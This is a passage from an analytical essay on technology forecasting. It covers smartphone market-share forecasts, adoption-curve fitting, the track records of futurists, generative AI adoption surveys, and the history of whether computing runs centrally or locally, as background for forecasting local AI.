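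About four years ahead, Gartner's forecast of the total was 23% too low and IDC's was 31% too low. Both firms forecast more than ten times the share that Windows won. They correctly placed Android first but gave it little more than half the share it won. They also expected BlackBerry to keep a substantial business, which had almost disappeared by 2015. Their forecasts for Apple were very good.

The Windows forecasts depended on Microsoft's alliance with Nokia. Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner Windows Phone To Leapfrog Apple* (2011) quotes Gartner as putting Microsoft second "solely by virtue of" that alliance. IDC's forecast assumed that Nokia's transition would go smoothly, though Nokia had not yet produced a Windows phone. IDC's first forecast gave Windows a 20.9% share in 2015, exactly Symbian's expected share for 2011. Weintraub (2011), in *IDC*, objected the same day that moving Symbian's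 share over to Windows would not be that easy. Weintraub added that the leading system had not existed three years earlier, and that an honest answer about 2015 would be "We haven't a clue".

In May 2015, Gartner (2015) blamed Windows Phone's poor sales on a "weak ecosystem" and a less desirable brand, and wondered whether software developers would follow Microsoft to the next version. In November, Gartner (2015) expected Windows to remain a small part of the market. Gartner (2016) reported that Windows had 0.6% of sales in the second quarter of 2016.

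### How many, whose and what for

Forecasters in 2011 tried to predict how many people would buy smartphones, which operating systems the phones would run and what people would do with them. They did best on the number of buyers, though they underestimated it. Yearly sales had already grown from 122 million in 2007 to 297 million in 2010, and prices were falling. Most future buyers were also easy to identify, because they already had a mobile phone and would eventually replace it. In May 2011, 83% of American adults had a cellphone of some kind, but only 35% had a smartphone.

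Those percentages come from Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), which also covers the years that followed. Where Pew asked about ownership more than once in a year, the table uses the last survey from that year.

| Year | Adults with a smartphone | Adults with a smartphone but no home broadband |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35% | |
| 2012 | 45% | |
| 2013 | 58% | 8% |
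| 2014 | 59% | |
| 2015 | 69% | 13% |
| 2016 | 77% | 12% |
| 2018 | 77% | 20% |
| 2019 | 81% | 17% |
| 2021 | 85% | 15% |
| 2023 | 90% | 15% |
| 2024 | 91% | 15% |
| 2025 | 91% | 16% |
| 2026 | 91% | 16% |

Pew switched from telephone interviews to web and paper questionnaires in 2023, which may account for some of the rise that year. Ownership has since levelled off at 91%. It is 97% among adults under 50 and 79% among those aged 65 or over.

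A forecast of total smartphone sales could still be accurate despite Nokia's failure, because someone who decided against a Windows phone usually bought another smartphone. Mistakes about individual companies largely cancelled out in the total, but in forecasts of market share they tended to grow. Developers wrote apps for the systems with the most users, and buyers chose the systems with the most apps, so a system that fell behind became harder to sell each year. App stores strengthened this effect and later gave Apple and Google a good deal of control over what people could install.

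The advantage of forecasting totals has limits. Forecasters in 1980 were off by a factor of more than a hundred when they predicted totals twenty years ahead for a product that hardly anyone could buy at the time. Gartner and IDC were predicting only four years ahead, for a product that hundreds of millions of people were already buying.

Forecasts of local AI involve both kinds of question. The number of people who will use AI in 2030 is a total, but the share of their questions that a local model will answer is closer to the problem of forecasting Windows Phone, because a few makers of phones and operating systems could change it greatly with one decision about a default.

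Forecasters were right about what people would use mobile phones for, but expected it far too early. A 1994 book by Bill Eager, quoted in Elon University's collection, predicted that American revenue from wireless data could approach $10 billion a year by 2000. European telecommunications companies then spent $105 billion on licences for third-generation (3G) wireless internet, strategy+business reported, but consumers were slow to start shopping on their phones. RCR Wireless' *#TBT*, a look back at 2001, reports that handset sales had jumped 46% to 412.7 million while the industry was still waiting for data use to take off. At the end of 2002, AT&T's former mobile division cut its planned 3G launch from 13 cities to four and postponed it to late 2004.

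In June 2011, an IDC analyst described shopping and banking by phone as daily tasks. Juliussen had expected much the same uses to make the home computer a necessity by 1990. A company that bought a licence or built a service for phone shopping and banking in 2000 would have needed enough money to wait about ten years.

### The home computer after the smartphone

Most Americans added a smartphone to their home internet connection, but for some the phone has replaced the home computer as the way to get online. The share of American adults who have a smartphone but no home broadband doubled from 8% in 2013 to 16% in 2026, although it was higher in 2018. Money is clearly part of the reason, since the share is 29% in households with incomes under $30,000 and 7% in those with $100,000 or more. Pew's question is about broadband, so some of these people may still have a computer at home.

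The phone is also a much more personal machine than the computer that the Census Bureau counted once per household, because it usually belongs to one person. It does a lot of computing itself, such as processing photographs and drawing the screen. But when its owner searches the web, asks for a route around traffic or opens a social network, servers in a data centre do much of the work. Cloud computing grew alongside the smartphone, and data centres did not become less important, though someone who had correctly predicted in 2007 that nine in ten American adults would own a powerful pocket computer by 2023 might have expected them to.

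## How adoption curves are fitted and where they go wrong

The share of people who have a technology usually follows an S-curve over time. It rises slowly while few people have the technology, then quickly, then slowly again when few people are left without it. Forecasters often fit such a curve to past adoption figures and extend it. They need an adoption ceiling, the highest share they think the technology will reach, which they must either assume or estimate from the same figures.

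### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest S-curve is the logistic. Let F be the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted. If the ceiling is 60% of households and 30% have the technology, F is 0.5. The logistic model is

dF/dt = rF(1 − F)

where dF/dt is the growth of F per year and r is a constant that sets the speed. Growth is proportional both to F, the people whom others can copy, and to 1 − F, the people still left to adopt. It is therefore fastest when F is one half. For calculations by hand it helps to know that the odds, F divided by 1 − F, grow by the same factor every year.

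In a logistic curve nobody can adopt until somebody else has. The Bass model, which marketing researchers use for new products, adds people who adopt without copying anyone:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p, the coefficient of innovation, is the yearly rate at which the remaining people would adopt even if nobody else had. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much that rate rises as others adopt. Suppose p is 0.01 and q is 0.3. At the start, 1% of eventual adopters adopt per year. When half have adopted, the pace is (0.01 + 0.15) × 0.5, or 8% a year, and when nine in ten have, it is 2.8%. If p is zero, the formula reduces to the logistic. To turn F into a number of buyers, the forecaster multiplies it by m, the size of the eventual market, which is the same quantity as the ceiling.

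### From two Census surveys to the year 2000

Suppose that a forecaster in 1990 had the first two Census figures for home computers, 8.2% of households in 1984 and 15.0% in 1989, and wanted one for 2000. With a logistic curve and an assumed ceiling of 50% of households, the calculation goes like this:

1. Divide by the ceiling. F was 8.2 ÷ 50 = 0.164 in 1984 and 15 ÷ 50 = 0.300 in 1989.
2. Work out the odds. They were 0.164 ÷ 0.836 = 0.1962 and 0.300 ÷ 0.700 = 0.4286.
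3. Find the growth factor. The odds grew by a factor of 0.4286 ÷ 0.1962 = 2.185 in five years.
4. Extend it. The year 2000 is 11 years after 1989, or 2.2 five-year periods, so the odds in 2000 are 0.4286 × 2.185^2.2 = 2.39.
5. Turn the odds back into households. F is 2.39 ÷ 3.39 = 0.705, and 0.705 × 50% is about 35%.

The table repeats this for two other ceilings and adds a forecast for 1993, the year of the next survey.

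| Assumed ceiling | Odds in 1984 | Odds in 1989 | Five-year growth factor | Forecast for 1993 | Forecast for 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.376 | 1.000 | 2.66 | 20.6% | 27% |
| 50% | 0.196 | 0.429 | 2.18 | 22.2% | 35% |
| 100% | 0.089 | 0.176 | 1.98 | 23.3% | 44% |
| Census count | | | | About 23% | 51.0% |

All three curves pass exactly through both surveys, so the surveys give no reason to prefer one. The forecast for 2000 depends almost entirely on the ceiling, and in 1990 the ceiling was a matter of opinion. Someone could have defended a ceiling of 30% on the grounds that only hobbyists and people who brought work home would ever want a computer.

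Waiting for the 1993 survey would have let forecasters solve for the ceiling from three surveys instead of assuming it, but the answer is extremely sensitive to the 1993 figure. A figure of 22.2% would have implied a ceiling of 50%, and 23.3% a ceiling of 100%. Census publications give the actual figure as 22.8% or, in the U.S. Census Bureau's later table, 22.9%, and that difference moves the implied ceiling from 67% to 71%. The higher figure gives a forecast of 40% for 2000, which is less accurate than the forecast from assuming that every household would eventually buy a computer.

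Even that assumption gave a forecast seven points too low, because growth sped up. In a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, the ratio of owners to non-owners grows at a constant rate, but the actual ratio grew by about 15% a year from 1984 to 1989 and by about 22% a year from 1997 to 2000. The ceiling could not have been calculated from the 1989, 1993 and 1997 surveys either, because ownership grew by about half in the first four years and by about 60% in the next four, and the percentage growth of a logistic curve can only fall.

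Dropping the ceiling does not solve the problem. Simple exponential growth fitted to the first two surveys gives 57% for 2000, slightly closer to the count than 44%. But it gives 81% for 2003, when the Census found 61.8%, and more than 100% of households by 2005.

The choice of data matters as much as the choice of curve. A forecaster who kept the Census figure for 1984 but used Compute!'s 20% for 1989 would have predicted 71% for 2000, assuming a ceiling of 100%.

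### Biased ceilings and growing errors

With more data points, a computer can estimate p, q and m together by finding the curve that fits best. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, examined how those estimates changed for twelve innovations as later observations were added. The estimate of m, the eventual number of adopters, was often close to the number who had adopted by the last observation, as if the product were about to stop spreading. Each 10% rise in observed penetration went with a rise of roughly 5% in the estimate of m and a fall of 10% in the estimate of q.

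Van den Bulte and Lilien then simulated adoption data from the Bass model itself, with some noise, so they knew the true ceiling and knew that the model was correct. The estimates were still biased. In conditions like those of real marketing studies, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and q 30% too high. This happens because many combinations of ceiling and speed fit the early part of an S-curve almost equally well, which is also why the 1993 calculation is so unstable. For six innovations, they also tried a more flexible model with added parameters, but the estimates changed even more as data accumulated.

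A ceiling fitted to early data can also be too high. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) found that the estimated ceiling falls as more data come in when adoption has a longer tail of late buyers than the Bass model allows for. A forecaster therefore cannot correct for the bias by adding a fifth to every ceiling. It would be better to publish forecasts for several ceilings and say which one seems most likely and why.

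Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured this for costs, which have long records. They gathered price histories for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, ranging from transistors to Japanese beer. For each technology, they made forecasts from past dates by extending the average yearly change over the previous five years, then compared them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

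They found that the average squared error grew roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m, here, is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from having the trend itself slightly wrong, which costs more with each year. With m at 5 the expression equals 1.2 for one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. Taking square roots, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one, and about nine times as large at twenty. These are errors in the logarithm of cost, so they multiply. If a one-year forecast is typically off by 10%, a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.6 and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of 2.4.

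A longer record helps. With 16 yearly changes instead of five, the expression for twenty years falls from 100 to 45. But Farmer and Lafond also found that the technologies whose costs fell fastest had the least predictable costs. These include computer memory, which local AI needs in large amounts.

Another common way to forecast costs is the experience curve, in which cost falls with the total number of units ever made rather than simply with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that they usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. So if both predict the same price for a chip in 2035, their agreement is only weak evidence that the price is right.

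### How often old forecasts came true

Most forecasts of technology come from someone's judgement rather than a fitted curve. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts score the list. Fewer than half of the forecasts had come true on time. The share was about 80% for computers and communication, and no higher than 50% for any other field. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the overall figure at about 45%. The best-rated forecasts included "pervasive business use of computers", and the worst included human hibernation for months or years.

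Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list. Muehlhauser argues that they were hugely overconfident if they meant that this many forecasts would come true. He also warns that many items were ambiguous and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so it is hard to know how difficult the forecasts were.

In *the future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay looked back at the same forecasts. He wrote that someone who in 1966 had extended past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Both reviews suggest that optimistic forecasts have done unusually well in computing. But most items on the 1967 list only required a technology to exist or be widely used by 2000, so the reviews don't make it easier to predict whether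 35% or 51% of households will own something in a given year.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) reviewed American predictions from that period and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The home computer fits this pattern, since people foresaw the machine much better than how families would use it.

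Reviewers can disagree sharply about the same kind of record. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky asked the research firm Arb Research to find and score predictions in the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions. The table shows the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Unlike Karnofsky's own hit rate, its last column counts every ambiguous case and near miss as wrong.

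| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if those count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky considers this respectable for casual remarks about the distant future, and uses it to argue that people should take today's more careful forecasts of advanced AI seriously. Luu, a software engineer, objects that forecasts that were nearly right were still wrong, and that Arb Research scored as right some statements that could not have been wrong. One such statement was that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest".

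Luu also scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Among those with enough specific predictions to score, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% correct, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting accelerating progress, got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%, on a list that a business partner had cited as 86% accurate. Karnofsky, relying on other people's scores, had called Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

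Luu is right that a prediction that could not turn out wrong should not count as a success. But strict scoring treats a forecast that comes true ten years late the same as one that never does. Juliussen expected people to bank and send mail from home computers by 1990. That forecast would score zero, although by the 2000s it was a good description of what people did. An investor with a loan to repay might well prefer Luu's method, but a legislator deciding which problems to prepare for would learn more from a score that gave some credit to forecasts that came true late.

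Luu and Wise also do not settle how much expertise helps. Luu found that people with deep knowledge of their field did much better. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, got about half of nine predictions right. However, Luu picked these people from memory and acknowledges that this could bias the result. Wise, who was not looking for successful forecasters, found that experts did hardly better than anyone else.

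Selection is an even bigger problem with the best-known predictions. The World Economic Forum's *10 predictions for the future that got it wildly wrong* (2016) starts with a 1903 opinion that the car was a fad and the horse was here to stay. Such a list includes only wrong predictions, so it cannot show how often people are wrong or whether they usually expect too little. Futurists who advertise their successes create the opposite bias. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right still has 20 successes to talk about.

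The same caution applies to better-documented cases. People retell the forecast of 900,000 mobile subscribers because it was so far off, and would not have retold one that was off by a fifth. Even Farmer and Lafond, who tested every forecast their data allowed, left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, but a forecaster in 1970 would not have known to leave it out.

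### Generative AI and the personal computer

Repeated surveys now track the use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) report that the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use it rose from 44.6% in August 2024 to 61.8% in May 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the same survey, gives 60.8% for August 2026. Each round covers about 5,000 people, so chance alone could easily produce a one-point fall.

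Fitting the logistic curve to the two August figures gives a forecast for August 2030 of 69% if the ceiling is 70%, 76% if it is 80%, and 85% if it is 100%. The ceiling still matters, but less than it did for home computers in 1990, because most of the possible growth has already happened. The starting figure matters too. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) first gave the August 2024 share as 39.4%, and comparing that with the latest figure would overstate two years of growth by five points.

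The economists compared AI with older technologies by counting years from each one's first mass-market product. Their starting points were the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. About 20% of working-age Americans used a PC after three years, and about as many used the internet after two. According to the figure published at the time, generative AI had reached 39.4% after two years. The internet took about five years to reach that level, and the PC about twelve. These results depend somewhat on the starting dates. Counting from the Apple II in 1977 would make the PC look four years slower.

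Use at work is another case in which an early comparison revealed little. In 2024, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, found that AI was spreading at work about as fast as the PC had. By August 2026, Harvard University reported that AI had reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the PC took, although the latest figure for use at work was lower, at 40.5%.

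How much people use AI is a separate matter. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, found that 75% of American adults had used generative AI and that 30% used it every day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that only a quarter of users use it daily, which would be about 15% of adults. Workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using it, according to Harvard University's figures. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI, but no task has an adoption rate above 70% among the workers who do it.

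None of these figures shows where the AI runs. The economists ask workers "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and whether they use it outside work, and they ask everyone else whether they use it. Someone who types into ChatGPT and someone who runs gpt-oss-120b at home would both answer yes, and both would count the same towards the 60.8% total.

A forecaster also can't assume that local AI will spread as fast as AI in general has. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that PCs and the internet are hard to compare with AI because they cost more and needed more infrastructure. A family in 1984 had to buy a computer, while people in 2022 could try ChatGPT in a browser on a machine they already had, because the provider's data centre did the computing. A local model can spread that quickly only if it runs well on hardware people already own.

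## Forecasts of where computing would be done

Someone could have correctly predicted that half of American households would own a computer in 2000 without knowing how much of the work those computers would do themselves. Since the 1960s, forecasters have expected computing to settle, in turn, in large central machines, on the desk, in central machines again, and close to the source of the data.

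### The computer utility

In 1961 the computer scientist John McCarthy said in a speech at MIT that computing "may someday be organized as a public utility", like the telephone system. *The Cloud Imperative* (Garfinkel, 2011) quotes him as saying that subscribers would pay only for the capacity they used. The idea depended on time-sharing, in which one computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves.

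Greenberger (1964), in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, compared computing with electricity in detail. Both were useful for almost anything. Three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or pay for about 30,000 additions, and the price of computing was falling while electricity rates had been flat for twenty years. Greenberger also noted differences. Sharing a computer among many small users could multiply the cost several times, and long jobs had to wait when demand was heavy. Even so, he predicted that, barring unforeseen obstacles, by 2000 an online service from an "information utility" might be as common as the telephone was in 1964. People would use it for credit cards, made-to-measure insurance and shopping from home. The utility would also record more and more of daily life and could sell studies based on the records, which Greenberger considered a benefit.

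History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* quotes Manley Irwin of the FCC, who wrote in 1966 that data centres would sell computing to the general public within a decade. General Electric, then a leader in time-sharing, believed in 1969 that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as rare as one with its own power plant. At the time, computers were expensive, programmers were scarce, and people widely believed that bigger machines gave more computing per dollar.

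Companies bought time-sharing but households did not. *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) found that it was a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer began to make it obsolete. *History of Computer Communications* calls time-sharing a "false hope" because telephone charges made it unprofitable once terminals were more than a hundred miles from the computer. Not every service can have been unprofitable, since the industry lasted another decade, but telephone charges were a serious handicap against personal computers, which needed no telephone line.

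In a 1970 conference paper, McCarthy (1972) proposed that homes have terminals connected by telephone to a time-shared computer, for reading, shopping, booking flights and keeping personal files. A suitable terminal then cost about $10,000, and he expected the price to fall to between $500 and $1,000 by 1975. In footnotes added in 2000, he wrote that the personalised reading lists and online reservations he had described had all happened, but conceded, "I did not anticipate the PC".

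The paper's storage prices help to explain why McCarthy expected households to share storage. Keeping a private copy of one book on a shared disk would have cost $5 to $10 a month. McCarthy expected a new laser device to lower that cost. It held a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, about as much as a basic phone holds today, but at $1 million only a shared service could afford one. According to a footnote, nobody, not even IBM, had imagined how far ordinary magnetic disks would improve. McCarthy had expected prices to fall, but not far enough for each household to own that much storage.

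Greenberger's forecast for 2000 was also too early. About four in five American households had a telephone in 1964, and 41.5% used the internet at home in 2000. Many of the services he described had arrived by then, but people used them on computers that could do a lot on their own. Companies later adopted computing closer to what he had forecast. Douglas Parkhill's 1966 book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* described a service that customers could expand at will, as if the supply were infinite. History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing* dates the wide use of such features to the 2010s, more than forty years after the book.

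### The stand-alone computer and the modem

Nearly all the computers that people brought home in the early 1980s were stand-alone machines. Baer observed in 1984 that stand-alone products such as videogames generally spread faster than networked ones such as interactive cable terminals. A company could design and sell a stand-alone product without making it work with equipment elsewhere, and usually without waiting for a regulator. Baer estimated that a stand-alone product took a few years to bring to market, while a network technology might take a decade or more.

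Baer nevertheless expected home computers to go online soon. Only 7% of those sold in 1983 had modems, the devices that connect a computer to a telephone line, but Baer thought more than half of those sold would have one by 1988. One reason was that better machines were replacing the cheapest ones. However, only about 15% of the better machines had modems, so that change alone would have raised the share to about 15% at most. The rest of the growth had to come from people finding something worth connecting to, and the videotex services that might have provided it closed in 1986.

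The forecast was probably several years too early. In 1997, fewer than half of the households with a computer used the internet at home. If most new home computers had come with a modem from 1988 on, more of their owners would probably have been online by then. The comparison is imperfect, because Baer was predicting what new machines would include, and some families surely owned modems they didn't use.

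Baer's general observation held up better, though the conditions behind it have changed. In 1984 a stand-alone product worked as soon as its owner plugged it in, while a networked one was unusable until the network was available. With AI, the stand-alone version may come later, because people needed only a browser to use ChatGPT.

### The network computer

In September 1995 Larry Ellison, the head of the database company Oracle, told a conference in Paris that the PC was "a ridiculous device", too complicated and expensive for most people. *The Oracle That Spoke Too Soon* (Smith, 2018) describes the network computer he proposed instead, which would cost under $500, have no disk, and fetch its programs and files from a server. Bill Gates of Microsoft replied that people would still need somewhere to store their programs and personal data.

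Oracle, Sun Microsystems, IBM and others promoted network computers. Computable, a Dutch computing magazine, reported that Ellison expected 100 million to be sold within three years, and expected them to outsell PCs by 2000. The same article gave IDC's forecast of 2.5 million by 2000. But definitions of a network computer were loose, and Computable also quoted an IDC analyst who expected 46 million in 2000.

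The table compares some of the forecasts with later counts. Thin clients include network computers and all other desktop machines that leave most of their work to a server. Redmond Channel Partner reported IDC's figures from August 2002, and Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported most of the other figures at the time.

| Period | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
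| 1997 | IDC, 1997 | 125,000 network computers | 144,000 |
| 1998 | IDC, 1998 | 510,000 thin clients | 368,450 |
| 1997–2000 | Ellison, 1997 | 100 million network computers | Fewer than 2.6 million |
| 2001 | IDC, 1997 | 6.6 million network computers | At most 1.09 million |
| 2002 | IDC, 1998 | 6.8 million thin clients | 1.4 million expected in August 2002 |

The outcome for 1997–2000 is an upper limit. It adds the counts for 1997 and 1998 to an assumed million for each of 1999 and 2000, because thin clients did not pass a million a year until 2001. Ellison's forecast was therefore at least about 40 times too high. IDC, which sold only research, made a forecast in 1997 that was close for that year but about six times too high for four years later.

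PC makers shipped 90 million machines in 1997, more than 600 for every network computer. They had cut prices in response to the threat from network computers. The average price of a desktop PC in American shops fell from $1,836 in January 1996 to less than $1,300 by the last quarter of 1997 (Miles, 1998, *Average PC price below $1,300*). Sun's network computer, the JavaStation, cost $995 with a keyboard, mouse and monitor (Lohr, 1996, *Sun Offering a Lower-Cost Network Computer*). Tech Monitor reports that Java, the programming language network computers relied on, was not ready, and that Sun could not ship JavaStations in quantity until the second half of 1998. By then FedEx and other early customers were choosing cheap PCs instead.

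Slow networks also hurt, Smith notes. But Ellison tried again in 2000 with a $199 machine, which failed too, so price and speed were not the whole problem. Another reason, which the newsletter editor Jerry Michalski gave in October 1996 in the Los Angeles Times' *Sun Launches Network PC--Without the ‘P’*, was that most people did not want to give up their disk drives and software and depend on a connection for everything. Michalski called the network computer "potentially a big niche", which turned out to be about right. IBM had sold about 100,000 network computers by mid-1998, according to Tech Monitor, which says the company positioned them as replacements for old mainframe terminals, whose users had no disk drive to give up. The wider thin-client market survives, and IDC (2023) expected sales of about 4.1 million units that year.

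Ellison was right that people would move much of their work to servers, but Gates was right about the kind of machine they would use. Most people reached those servers from PCs and phones with plenty of storage and processing power of their own. Smith therefore gives Ellison's forecast too much credit in concluding that he "was just early", a conclusion based on how much work now happens on the web and how closely Google's Chromebook resembles the network computer.

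### The cloud and the edge

In 2005 Nicholas Carr revived the comparison with electricity in *The End of Corporate Computing*, an essay in MIT Sloan Management Review. He argued that companies would stop running their own computers and buy computing from a central supplier, as factories had given up their own generators. Cloud computing, in which customers rent processing and storage over the internet, then grew into a huge industry. Carr was right about the direction, but many companies still run their own computers. He wrote that this traditional model was unlikely to survive in the long run, but he gave no date, so nobody can say when the forecast should have come true.

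The next forecasts predicted a return to local computing. In a 2016 talk on the end of cloud computing, Peter Levine of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that self-driving cars and drones would collect too much data, and need answers too quickly, to rely on a distant data centre. Computing would therefore move to the edge, meaning machines close to where the data is collected. Self-driving cars do process their camera images on board, as Levine expected, but cloud computing did not end.

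Van der Meulen (2018), in *What Edge Computing Means for Infrastructure and Operations Leaders*, reported that companies created and processed about 10% of their data outside a central data centre or the cloud, and that Gartner expected this share to reach 75% by 2025. The ratio of data processed outside to data processed inside would have had to rise from 1:9 to 3:1, or by about 60% a year for seven years. By comparison, the ratio of home computer owners to non-owners never grew by more than about 22% a year between any two of the Census surveys from 1984 to 2000.

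No published count shows that companies reached 75%, and Gartner's later forecasts suggest that they didn't. *Market Guide for Edge Computing Platforms*, a page from the edge software company ZEDEDA, quotes Gartner as predicting "more than two-thirds" by 2028. Gartner probably wouldn't predict that if it believed the share had already reached three quarters. But the wording changed from data that companies generate to data that they manage, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Intelligent Tech Channels printed a third version, which gave 50% by 2022.

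Even an accurate count of the data processed at the edge would be weak evidence about local AI. A factory camera that checks thousands of images an hour and discards nearly all of them processes a lot of data at the edge, but the factory's staff might still send all their questions to a model in a data centre. Most edge computers also belong to companies rather than individuals.

### A pendulum or layers

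Levine's talk drew on a common account of computing history, in which work swings back and forth between the centre and the edge. In that account, mainframes gave way to PCs, PCs gave way to the cloud, and the cloud would give way to devices. In the rival account, each new kind of computing is added to the older ones, which keep growing.

The decline of the time-sharing industry supports the pendulum view, because its customers left a working central service for machines on their desks. Most of the other evidence favours the layers view. IBM's customers were still using mainframes in 1998, long after the PC arrived, and had replaced only the terminals. Households kept buying computers even as more of what they did moved onto the web. Smartphones did replace home broadband, but only for a minority.

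The two accounts can be reconciled, because the pendulum is usually about shares of computing and the layers are about amounts. If data centres' share of some kind of computing falls from 90% to 50% over ten years while the total grows tenfold, the pendulum has swung a long way, but the data centres are doing more than five times as much work as before. Local AI could likewise become the default while providers go on building data centres, so new data centres are poor evidence that local AI will stay niche.

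Where computing was done also depended on the task. McCarthy wanted time-sharing companies to sell calculation and text editing, among other services, but both moved to the PC because they need only a program and the user's own files. Airline reservations and credit checks stayed on central computers because many people have to see and change the same record. Documents and photographs moved to the PC, then partly back to servers once people had several devices and fast enough connections.

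By this test, many requests to a language model could be handled either on the user's own machine or on a remote one. Explaining a tax form or rewriting a letter takes only the model and the user's text, so it can be done on any machine that the model fits. Booking a flight needs the airline's computer wherever the model runs. Unlike reservations, tasks of the first kind can be done in either place, so cost, quality and defaults will have more influence on where they are done.

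### Whether AI will follow the PC

In *Software is Changing (Again)*, a June 2025 talk, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared language models to the computers of the 1960s. He said the models are expensive to run, so they sit in data centres, and people share them through thin clients because no single user could keep such a machine busy. According to Circleback's summary, *Andrej Karpathy Keynote at YC AI Startup School*, he thought personal computing with these models had not arrived because it was not yet economical, though Apple's small Mac Mini desktops showed some promise.

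Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, goes further and predicts that the AI people rely on every day "will increasingly reside on personal devices", while training the most advanced models would stay in data centres. Ahn, who teaches public policy, notes that phones and laptops increasingly have chips designed for AI, that small models are improving, and that a device can search its owner's files to give a small model information it lacks. Like many forecasts of local AI, this one has no date or quantity, so a rise from 1% to 3% in the share of questions answered on personal devices would satisfy it.

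The main weakness of the comparison is that early home computers had little competition. Buyers in 1983 mostly used them for games, learning and programming, and few could have had those things at home any other way for the price. A person with a local model can usually use a more capable one through an app on the same device, often for free. That person will turn to the local model only if it offers something the app does not, such as privacy or offline use, or if the device uses it automatically.

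The comparison works better for offices. Time-sharing customers already had a good service, but they switched to PCs anyway. They had paid for time-sharing by use, while a PC cost little extra to run once bought. The nearest equivalents today are programmers and companies that run long tasks and pay a provider by the token. A good enough local model could save them money, whereas someone on a free plan would save nothing.

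Communication is also much faster and cheaper now. In 1970 McCarthy calculated that a typed page would take 20 seconds to arrive over an ordinary telephone line. A 100-megabit home connection carries the same page in about a quarter of a millisecond. People once had a strong reason to compute at their desks because they paid telephone charges to use a distant computer, but sending a question to a chatbot costs almost nothing. The argument for computing locally still applies to continuous video, to places with no signal and to machines that must react at once, which were Levine's examples.

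The network computer may be a closer precedent for local AI than the PC, although it relied on central servers and local AI runs on the user's device. It was cheaper and more limited than the PCs people already had. PC makers cut their prices, and the network computer kept only the customers who did not mind its limits. AI providers could respond to local models similarly, by cutting prices or making their free plans more generous. The precedent is imperfect because a network computer was a separate machine that somebody had to decide to buy, while a local model can come on a phone that its owner was going to buy anyway. The model then only needs to be good enough that people leave it switched on.

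Ahn also expects personal AI to be safer in one respect. If every investment firm used the same central model, one mistaken assumption could spread through the markets, whereas many different personal systems would make different mistakes. This benefit depends on how much the systems differ, and Ahn expects the core of each to be trained centrally, so a million personalised copies of one model could still share its flaws.

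Personalisation does not require local inference either. An assistant such as OpenClaw can use files on a laptop to adapt to its owner's habits, even if its model runs entirely in a data centre.

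## The cost of running a model on a device and in a data centre

The computer utility forecasts of the 1960s relied on Grosch's law, an economic rule that favoured large, shared machines. Herb Grosch, an early computing expert, proposed in 1953 that to do a calculation ten times as cheaply, you must do it a hundred times as fast. Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes the original passage, in which a multiplication on a desk calculator costs about four cents, while a big machine does a million an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent.

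If a machine does a hundred times as many calculations per hour at a tenth of the cost each, it costs ten times as much per hour. Computing power therefore rises with the square of the price, which is the better-known form of the law. Ten companies that gave up their own small computers and shared one large one would each get ten times as much computing for the same money.
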